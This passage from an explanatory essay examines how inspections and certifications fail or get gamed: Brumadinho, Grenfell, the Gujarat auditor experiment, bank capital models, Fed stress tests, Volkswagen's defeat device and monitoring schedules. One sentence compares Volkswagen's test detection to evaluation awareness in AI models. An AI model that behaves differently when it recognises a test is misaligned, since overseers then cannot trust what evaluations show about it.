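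According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks lawsuits against companies, the subsidiary in the German case reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, and its recommendations were largely ignored. Its staff then noted that the dam did not reach the necessary factor of safety, but switched to a new, faulty method of calculation and certified it anyway. Unlike at Ali Enterprises, the assessors seem to have found the problem, but the certificate needed only a yes or a no, so it left out the worrying number in the engineers' calculations.

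Vale chose and paid the assessor. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit* summarises the allegation in Brazil that TÜV SÜD certified the dam to avoid losing Vale as a client. Both companies deny that their senior staff knew the dam was unsafe. One substantial point in their favour is that engineers hired by Vale's lawyers to investigate the collapse reported in December 2019 that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress beforehand. That would excuse an inspector who relied on cracks and movement sensors, but it is a weaker excuse for an engineer whose own calculation had already shown almost no safety margin.

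In July 2019 a court in Minas Gerais, where the mine is, held Vale liable for all damage from the collapse. More than seven years after the collapse, no court has decided the criminal cases or the civil claim against TÜV SÜD in Munich. A criminal trial opened in Belo Horizonte on 23 February 2026. The court will hear survivors, witnesses and defendants until May 2027, and the judge may then send the case to a jury, according to Agência Brasil (2026). *Brazil court reinstates charges against former Vale CEO* reports that a higher court reinstated the charges against Fabio Schvartsman, Vale's former chief executive, in April 2026, bringing the number of defendants to 16. Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish their investigation of TÜV SÜD in late 2026 or early 2027. In the civil case, about 1,400 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from the company. After three days of hearings in May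 2026, the court said it would hear technical experts and witnesses, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), published by the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead.

### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, burned on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died. Builders had recently covered it in plastic foam insulation and, over that, aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, blamed government, builders and designers as well as manufacturers, and described how certificates for cladding and insulation had become "a powerful marketing tool".

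The important test for insulation was BS 8414, in which a laboratory builds a full-size section of wall and sets fire to it. Inside Housing explains that a pass applied only to the exact wall tested, down to the type of rivet and the gaps between the panels. It could not show that one product was safe on tall buildings in general. But manufacturers wanted to sell insulation for every kind of wall. Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, had learned that its rival Kingspan was using a single pass to do so.

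Celotex failed its first test in February 2014. For the second, it put fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points in the wall, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards. The Independent reported that the inquiry found Celotex had done this "with the complicity of BRE", the Building Research Establishment, which ran the laboratory. At the hearings, former BRE staff denied helping Celotex to pass.

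Even an honest pass would have shown little about Grenfell Tower, because the test wall had cement panels on the outside while the tower had panels with a plastic core. Anyone who read the details of the test could have worked this out. Celotex benefited both from a falsified test and from customers who assumed that a result for one wall applied to the product in general.

Arconic, the maker of the panels, got its certificate by leaving out test results rather than by tampering with a test. It sold flat sheets, which other companies cut to size and then either riveted to the wall or folded into shallow trays, called cassettes, that hung from rails. The cassettes burned much worse than the riveted sheets. Arconic had data showing this from early 2005, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*, but it did not give the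 results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certified the panels in 2008. The builders used cassettes at Grenfell. In February 2014 Arconic's UK sales manager was told that the fire classification in the certificate should not be relied on, but two months later she was still using the certificate to win the Grenfell order, according to another Inside Housing article.

Manufacturers paid for both the tests and the certificates. The BBA could reasonably object that a company had hidden evidence from it, as Andersen did over Chewco's reserve accounts. But hidden evidence doesn't excuse the certificate for Kingspan's K15 insulation. In 2009 Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building inspectors, certified that this plastic foam had limited combustibility. This was untrue, and a competent reader of the test data should have noticed. The inquiry thought the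 BBA had never resolved the conflict between keeping its customers and examining their products strictly.

Nobody had been charged when the Grenfell Tower inquiry reported. In 2024 the police were investigating 58 people and 19 companies and organisations, and expected no charges before late 2026, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report*. Any trial would start in 2027 at the earliest.

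### How false the usual reports were in Gujarat

Disasters are a poor guide to how often certificates are wrong, because inquiries are held only after something has failed. Measuring how often they are wrong requires rechecking a sample of ordinary inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, and also tested a remedy, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

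Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, samples the air and water leaving the plant, and sends its report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the court allowed an audit team to audit at most 15 plants a year, barred firms from keeping the same client for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who reported falsely. Plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

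Hardly anyone believed the reports, and the regulator, which considered them useless for enforcement, gave most of them only a formal review. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At that price the auditor could not have taken all the samples and must have invented at least some of the readings.

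The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to these audits. They picked 233 plants at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
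- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

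An auditor in the bottom group therefore earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than one in the top group. A plant that wanted a false report would have had to offer more than a token bribe, although a single false reading might not have changed the auditor's average by much.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The clearest results are for particulates, the fine dust from a plant's boiler chimney, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table shows the share of readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

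| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particulates, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, but the back-check readings were spread widely, and some were far below it. They would have bunched too if the plants had been controlling their pollution just well enough to comply. Auditors had apparently written down an unremarkable pass even for some of the cleanest plants, because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one. Burgstahler and Dichev found a similar bunching of small profits in company accounts, but here the back-checks show that the cause was false reporting.

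Under the old system, the auditors reported about 85% of readings across all the pollutants as within the limits, while the back-checks found about 56%. Roughly 29 of every 100 readings were false passes. The new system cut that to about 5, a fall of around 80%.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants in the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore doesn't explain this difference. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it honestly when the terms of the job rewarded honesty.

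### What happened to the pollution

Honest reports do little for people living downstream unless the plants pollute less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new system. Almost all of this came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

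The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which cut their pollution but still broke the law. This made sense for them because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when it found a plant at more than ten times a limit, but in under 10% when the plant was at up to 1.5 times the limit. A slightly dirty plant that had been falsely reported as clean therefore risked little from an honest report.

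The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because those plants had long records of violations and their other readings were also very high. Either way, the evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

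The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The pollution auditors reported under the new system had been gradually falling as plants cleaned up, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. This compares one year with another, though, so something else could also have changed. Back-checks may also have helped on their own. When auditors working under the old system learned that one of their plants had just been back-checked, their reports on other plants under that system became more accurate.

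Each change might fail alone. Random assignment stops a plant from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the plant can still offer a bribe, and without back-checks nobody would notice the false report. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor still needs to please the plants that might hire it next year. Higher pay without either would just make false reports more profitable. This is a good argument for keeping the three changes together, but it comes from economic reasoning, not from the experiment's results. The experiment also lasted only two years, and with more time the plants or auditors might have started bribing the back-checkers.

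Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, software assigns the auditors so that neither the plants nor the regulator's staff can choose them. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, adds that the scheme includes a set fee and rechecks by academic experts. The 80% fall in false reports was measured in the original experiment, before the statewide rollout.

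In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors that also require random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and the auditors' listed duties include audits assigned by a project's own developer. If developers can still pick their auditors in practice, the rules will lack the part of the Gujarat reform that stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor.

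The Gujarat system would have suited some of the three disasters better than others. At Brumadinho, a second engineer whom Vale had not chosen could have repeated the stability calculation for a tiny fraction of the cost of the collapse. At Ali Enterprises, an unannounced second visit might have found the locked exits. For Celotex, someone independent would have had to buy the insulation from a builders' merchant and build the test wall, because a newly assigned laboratory might also have accepted whatever wall Celotex built.

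### Competition and who pays

Competition normally pushes a business to give customers what they want, which for an inspector may mean a pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer after failing their car.

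The test fee is small compared with the repair business a garage could lose by failing a car. Suppose a garage earns $20 from a test and $400 a year from a regular customer's repairs. If failing the car creates a one-in-ten chance of losing that customer, it costs the garage an average of $40 a year, twice the fee. When the state restricts test prices, garages cannot compete much on price, and leniency is one of the few other ways to attract customers.

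Bennett and colleagues found that differences between vehicles, such as drivers in busy areas having better cars, were very unlikely to explain the pattern. Competition also had more effect on cars built before 1996, whose results were easier to manipulate. These cars had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could defeat by making a temporary adjustment or testing a cleaner car instead. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did. Each extra competitor increased leniency, by smaller and smaller amounts, up to about the sixth.

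This evidence is observational, so it is weaker on cause and effect than the evidence from Gujarat. But it comes from a far larger market and suggests that licensing more inspectors, a common response to long queues and high prices, can make inspections worse.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply Western brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

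Some of these differences may come from the factories. A buyer might pay for audits mainly at the suppliers it worries about, which would then have more violations to find. The study also had no back-checks, so it counts the violations auditors reported rather than those that existed. Still, the results on experience and training suggest that money is not the whole explanation. An honest auditor who doesn't know what a safe exit looks like can also pass a dangerous factory, and changing who pays for the audit would not give the auditor that knowledge.

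### Inspections that reduced injuries and theft

Michael Power's argument that audits can become rituals fits the cheap reports in Gujarat very well, but less so where researchers have compared inspected and uninspected workplaces and measured the harm that inspections are meant to prevent. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) did this in California, where the workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. The study compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen.

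Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms compared with the others, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which inspectors do not write. An employer can discourage claims, but more easily for a sprained wrist than for a lost hand. If only minor claims had disappeared, costs would be unlikely to have fallen by a larger percentage than the number of injuries.

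Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested whether audits reduced theft in 608 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken arranged for some to be told before building started that an audit was certain. To estimate the missing money, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. They then used local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost, and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. They had also built short test roads to measure how much material is lost during honest construction.

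In villages with the usual chance of an audit, about 28% of the claimed spending was missing, compared with about 19% in villages where an audit was certain. For a road with a claimed cost of $10,000, the difference is about $900 more spent on the road. Inviting villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money had little effect on average.

The inspectors in California and Indonesia worked for the government, and the people they inspected could not choose them or switch to others. So these studies show that inspection can work, but not that private certificates do. In Olken's study, project officials in villages that expected an audit also partly got around it by hiring more of their own relatives. The auditors were good at spotting missing gravel and padded invoices, but they had little reason to object to who got the jobs.

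## Bank models and emissions tests known in advance

Random assignment and surprise visits help when the inspector is the weak point, but much less when a regulation sets out the whole test. An auditee can then prepare months ahead, and even an honest laboratory will record a good result. Banks and carmakers have worked under such tests for decades. A regulator could keep the test secret, but secrecy has drawbacks too, and American bank regulators have spent two years arguing about them.

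### Letting banks estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses first. The first international agreement on bank capital, signed in Basel in 1988, required banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets and gave nearly every loan to a company a weight of 100%. A €100 million loan therefore needed €8 million of capital whether the borrower was Siemens or a struggling nightclub chain. This gave banks a reason to prefer riskier companies, which paid more interest for the same capital.

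Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to fix this. If its supervisor approved, a bank could use its own model to estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. A formula written by the regulators then turned that estimate into a capital requirement.

Take a default probability of 1%. The formula assumes that in a terrible year, of a kind expected once in a thousand, about 14% of such borrowers default. In the simpler version of the approach, the bank loses 45% of each unsecured loan that defaults. After subtracting the losses of an ordinary year and adjusting for a loan that lasts two and a half years, the formula requires capital of 7.4% of the loan. Other estimates give these results for a €100 million loan:

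| Bank's estimate of default risk | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | €9.2 million |
| 4% | €11.2 million |

A bank that reports a 1% default risk for a borrower whose true risk is 2% needs €1.8 million less capital for the same loan. Supervisors will struggle to prove that the estimate is too low, because whether a single borrower defaults doesn't show if the risk was 1% or 2%. They need years of data on many borrowers.

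The economist Jon Danielsson had warned about this kind of regulation in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002). He proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. Part of his argument doesn't depend on banks being dishonest. A risk model treats market prices as unaffected by what the bank does. But if many banks use similar models, a fall in prices leads them all to cut their risk at once by selling the same assets, which pushes prices down further, an effect that doesn't appear in data from calm years.

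Danielsson also pointed out that value at risk, the measure regulators then used for banks' trading, is easy to manipulate. The usual version is the loss a bank should exceed on no more than 1% of days. Suppose a portfolio has a 2% chance of losing €10 million on a given day and otherwise loses nothing, so its value at risk is €10 million. If a trader rearranges it to have a 0.9% chance of losing €50 million, the value at risk falls to zero, although the average loss more than doubles.

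### What German loans revealed

Taken literally, Danielsson's claim is probably too strong, because a biased model can still tell a safe borrower from a risky one. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used data on individual German loans to measure this bias. When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, the banks that chose the new approach moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under a bank's own model with loans still under the standard weights.

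Actual default rates exceeded the estimates that banks used for regulation by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, according to the working-paper version of *The limits of model-based regulation* by Behn and colleagues. If the true default risk is 2%, an error of that size leaves the bank with 8% to 20% too little capital against the loan. In the paper's 2014 draft, loans made under the model-based approach also had higher default and loss rates than other loans, but significantly lower risk weights.

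Honest mistakes could explain some of this, because the period included the financial crisis, when a model fitted to good years would predict too few defaults, as the American mortgage models did. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the new approach, which suggests that the people setting the rates knew about the extra risk. Behn and colleagues also found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it, which honest mistakes would not easily explain.

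American evidence points the same way. When several banks share one large loan, each separately estimates the borrower's default risk. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks short of capital tended to report lower risk than the other lenders on the same loan.

In Germany, the gains went mainly to large banks, which could afford to build the models. Their capital requirements fell and they lent more, at the expense of small banks that kept the standard weights.

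### The floor under the models

Behn, Haselmann and Vig argue that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further complexity. Their later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), gives the leverage ratio as an example. It compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of their riskiness, so the bank has no risk estimate to understate. But because safe and risky loans then require the same capital, it also brings back the old incentive to lend to riskier borrowers, such as nightclubs.

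The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, added a leverage ratio after the crisis and, in December 2017, a floor on the results of banks' models. Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give €100 billion and the bank's model gives €55 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, and its minimum capital at 8% rises from €4.4 billion to €5.8 billion. The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

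The floor limits how much a bank can gain from optimistic estimates, but a bank above the floor still gains whenever it lowers its risk estimates. At the floor, the capital requirement depends on the standard weights, so the bank again has a reason to choose the riskiest borrowers within each weight. A regulator that wants capital to follow risk has to make its own estimates if it doesn't trust the bank's.

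### The case for a secret stress test

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, uses its own models to stress-test large banks. The first American stress test, in 2009, was an ad hoc attempt to restore confidence in the banks, as Michael Barr, then at the Treasury, recalls in his speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Every year the Fed now imagines a severe recession, for example with unemployment at 10%, and projects how far each bank's capital would fall.

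The test result helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. If a bank's capital falls from 13% to 10% of risk-weighted assets in the test, it must hold those 3 points, plus an allowance for dividends, as a buffer on top of its minimum. Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its models. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), in 2019 it began to publish more about some equations and variables, and to show how the models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. It still kept part of the models secret.

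Barr, now a Fed governor, gave the fullest defence of secrecy when he voted against publishing the models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) expects banks to buy more of the assets whose risk the models understate. Investment bankers did much the same with the rating agencies' published models before 2008. He also expects banks to use temporary hedges that would reduce losses in the Fed's scenario but that no bank could realistically maintain in a crisis.

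Some of the harm would come from banks thinking alike. If the Fed's model is lenient on a certain kind of property loan, every bank has a reason to hold those loans, and the banks will lose money together when the model proves wrong. Banks may also put less effort into their own risk management once they know the Fed's model. Barr calls this a "model monoculture".

He also worries that public consultation would leave the test outdated. Banks will object to features that raise their requirements and stay silent about mistakes in their favour, so revisions will tend to lower requirements. An earlier stress test, for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, became outdated after their regulator published its models in full as a formal rule. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the models while the rule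 was in force, and that the house-price scenario was too mild. The test badly underestimated the companies' losses, and the government had to rescue both in 2008. The case shows how a test written into a rule can stop changing, though publication alone did not cause the failure.

### The case for publishing it

Banks object that a secret test sets their capital requirements using equations they cannot check. A mistake in the Fed's model could cost a bank billions, and nobody outside the Fed could find it. Banks also can't plan well if their requirements jump from year to year for reasons they don't know. In December 2024 their trade groups sued the Fed, claiming that the secrecy violated due process and the law on how agencies make rules. In a statement reproduced in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the groups blame flawed models for making credit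 scarcer and more expensive.

In a 2019 paper for a Boston Fed conference, Guynn argued for disclosure on democratic grounds. He said that secrecy undermines the Fed's legitimacy, so the Fed should withhold information only to prevent a specific, serious and immediate harm, such as a panic, or to encourage banks to share confidential information. But gaming does its harm too slowly to meet that standard. Each bank's portfolio shifts a little every year, and no single shift would count as an immediate harm.

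*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) models the choice as a trade-off in which publishing leads banks to game the test, but secrecy can stop them from making socially useful investments for fear of failing it. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose a bank can either make some loans or buy safe government bonds, which earn it nothing extra. The bank knows whether the loans are sound or reckless, but the regulator does not. If the bank makes the loans and they pass the regulator's test, it gains 6 from sound loans and 3 from reckless ones. If they fail, it loses 8. The loans pass if the regulator's model turns out to be lenient and fail if it turns out to be strict.

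| What the bank knows about the test | Expected gain from sound loans | Expected gain from reckless loans | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is lenient | 6 | 3 | makes either kind |
| Secret, with a 50% chance of passing | −1 | −2.5 | makes neither |
| Secret, with a 60% chance of passing | 0.4 | −1.4 | makes only the sound loans |

A secret, slightly easier test works best here. Reckless lending is less profitable, so a smaller chance of failing the test is enough to deter it. This illustrates Leitner and Williams's finding that a regulator can solve the underinvestment problem by making the test easier instead of publishing the model.

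But the solution depends on the bank gaining different amounts from the two kinds of loan. If reckless loans also gained 6, the bank would make both kinds or neither, whatever the chance of passing. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk, or when a shortage of capital would do society little harm. The second condition seems to fit the largest American banks poorly. The theory therefore gives some support to partial secrecy, which is roughly what the Fed had from 2019, but it doesn't establish how much the Fed should reveal.

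### The Fed opens its models

In October 2025 the Fed published its stress-test models anyway and asked for comments on the models, proposed changes to them and a new procedure for future disclosure (Federal Reserve 2025). Barr complained that the Fed had published the models before anyone could comment on whether it should, and that it could not undo this. He said the Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

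Barr also objected to the revised models. Using the new models for credit, market and operational risk in the 2024 or 2025 test would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed argued that changes to its income model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely on the banks' own estimates, which gives banks a reason to make them more optimistic, as in the German case.

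In February 2026 the Fed left the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented again and called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, saw the old system as the problem, and in September she promised to "finally close the book on an opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework", according to *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* (Schroeder, 2026).

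The Federal Reserve's board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Federal Reserve (2026) aims for greater transparency and less volatile capital requirements. It will now invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any important changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results, so a bank whose result worsens from 3% to 5% will at first face a requirement based on 4%. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their total.

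Banks with large trading businesses will now face two different market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This should make gaming harder, because a hedge that pays off in only one of the shocks will no longer be enough. The Fed could have preserved more surprise by publishing the models and holding back the scenarios until it had the banks' balance sheets, but it opened both to comment.

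Barr cast the only vote against. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would go further and stop using the test to set capital. He would keep it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. Banks would then have less to gain from beating the test, but the Fed would need some other way to make them hold more capital when it found a problem. The trade groups got most of what they wanted, and on 3 December they told the court they were dropping their lawsuit, Hill (2026) reported in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*.

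Only a recession will show who was right. The published models have not yet set any bank's requirements, so there is no evidence of how much banks will game them. The history of car testing suggests it could be a lot.

### How a Volkswagen recognised the laboratory

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in Europe, an approved laboratory has to measure its emissions. Until 2017, a technician put the car on rollers and drove it through a fixed sequence of speeds, the New European Driving Cycle. It covered 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and a few seconds at 120 kilometres an hour. The fixed cycle made results comparable between cars, but it also meant that carmakers' engineers knew what speed the car would be doing at each second.

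Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software used this knowledge to detect the test. According to the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can reach 100 kilometres an hour without anyone turning the steering wheel. *How They Did It* (Contag and colleagues, 2017) examined the code and found that it also checked the distance the car had covered since it was started against stored curves for official tests.

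If the drive matched the test, the car cleaned its exhaust properly. On the road, it switched to settings that let out far more nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Full cleaning used more fuel in some models and more of a liquid additive in others, so Volkswagen had a practical reason to avoid it. The car's test recognition was far less advanced than evaluation awareness in an AI model, but it distorted test results in the same way.

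The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, helped expose the fraud while trying to prove that diesels sold in America were cleaner than European ones. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in May 2014, showed a Volkswagen Jetta emitting 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens had passed in a Californian regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment was probably not at fault.

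Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the cars again in 2015 and still found high emissions on the road. Road measurements alone couldn't prove what the software was doing, and Volkswagen admitted what it did only after regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels. The EPA made the case public on 18 September 2015, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

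### Lawful tuning to the test

Carmakers can also do well on a known test without software that detects it. The old European rules gave them a good deal of freedom in preparing a car for its test. An engineer could, without making a false statement, pump up the tyres, choose a version with no heavy extras, or start with a fully charged battery so that the engine burned less fuel recharging it.

Technology that really saved fuel could also perform better in the test than on the road. The car stood still for almost a quarter of the European test cycle, so a system that switches off the engine at traffic lights saved more fuel in the laboratory than it would for someone who drove mostly on motorways. Carmakers therefore had a reason to invest in that system rather than one that saves fuel at high speed.

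Test results mattered more from 2009, when the EU set binding targets for the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each company's new cars, with fines for missing them. The ICCT tracked the gap between the official figures and what drivers recorded on the road in its *From Laboratory to Road* reports. According to the 2016 edition, cars emitted 9% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory in 2001 and 42% more in 2015, and the gap widened mostly after the EU set the targets.

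Between 2001 and 2015, the average official figure for a new car fell from about 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre to about 120. Adding the gap between official and on-road emissions gives roughly 185 grams on the road in 2001 and 170 in 2015. The official figure fell by 50 grams but on-road emissions fell by only about 15, so some 70% of the official improvement did not occur in actual driving. Besides gaming, heavier traffic or more air conditioning would also widen the gap, but those are unlikely to have changed so much just as the targets arrived.

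Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, also found "startling increases in gaming" of the EU ratings and asked who lost by it. Car buyers seem the obvious victims, because a driver whose car uses 6 litres per 100 kilometres instead of the expected 5 will buy 150 extra litres of fuel over 15,000 kilometres.

But that driver would have paid more for a car with technology that really achieved 5 litres. Gaming saves the carmaker that cost, and competition leads it to pass some of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. Being misled about fuel use harms a buyer only if they would otherwise have chosen a different car. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the lower prices outweighed the harm from bad choices over a wide range of assumptions, so buyers were better off even when they believed the false ratings. The harm fell on everyone affected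 by the extra CO2, the people the policy was meant to protect.

This also helps explain why gaming spread. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Reynaert and Sallee calculate that an emissions policy roughly triples what a single firm gains from gaming when the others are honest. Customers had little reason to punish gaming, and an honest carmaker had to spend more than its rivals to reach the same official figure.

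### Pollution on unwatched days

Knowing when a measurement will happen can be as useful as knowing what it involves. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors take a sample only one day in six, on a schedule that the EPA publishes in advance. Eric Zou used satellite images to estimate particle pollution around these monitors on all six days in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021).

The six-day cycle allows an unusually clean comparison between monitored and unmonitored days. Traffic and factories follow a seven-day week, so over time the monitors sample each day of the week equally often, and no natural process should make the air cleaner every sixth day. But Zou found about 1.6% more pollution on unmonitored days. The difference was larger when pollution was high and an area risked breaking the federal standard.

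Local governments may have helped produce it. They were about 10% more likely to issue public warnings about bad air, which ask people to drive less, on days when the monitors were running. Such warnings protect people's lungs on any day, but they help the city's pollution record only on monitored days.

An average of 1.6% is small next to Volkswagen's 35 times the limit, and the true level of pollution is close to the measured one. Cities and factories can't switch off most of their emissions for a day, whereas software can change a car's settings in a moment. How misleading a known test can be seems to depend on how easily the auditee can change its behavior during the test. Monitors that run every day remove the problem, and they have become cheaper since the EPA designed the schedule.

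### Moving the test onto the road

In 2017 Europe began to test new car models on the road for nitrogen oxides and particles, with the kind of portable equipment used to catch Volkswagen. A test drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes city streets, country roads and motorway. The rules limit the temperature, altitude and driving style, so an engineer can still prepare for the test, but traffic and weather make it much harder to recognise. Diesels approved under these rules emit far less nitrogen oxide on ordinary roads than the previous generation.

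The road test doesn't limit CO2. For CO2, Europe introduced a longer and faster laboratory cycle that allows less freedom in preparing the car, and required new cars from 2021 to carry a meter that records their real fuel use. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about a fifth more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory. That is about half the gap of 2015, which was measured with poorer data.

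Plug-in hybrids have done much worse. These cars have a battery that owners can charge from the mains and an engine for when the battery runs out. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes, and the official figure combines them using an assumed share of electric driving, called the utility factor. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. Its average is 30 grams per kilometre if the owner drives 80% of the distance on electricity, but 120 grams if the electric share is 20%.

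Those two percentages are close to the real ones. Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids* describes an ICCT study of about 920,000 cars registered between 2021 and 2023, for which the official calculation assumed about 80% and the cars' own meters indicated about 20%. Cars registered in 2023 emitted 4.6 times their official figure. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Ποια είναι η μέση πραγματική κατανάλωση καυσίμου των plug in υβριδικών αυτοκινήτων* (2026) reports that a Fraunhofer study of a million cars found a further reason for the gap, which is that many plug-in hybrids run their engine even when the battery has charge because the electric motor isn't strong enough alone.

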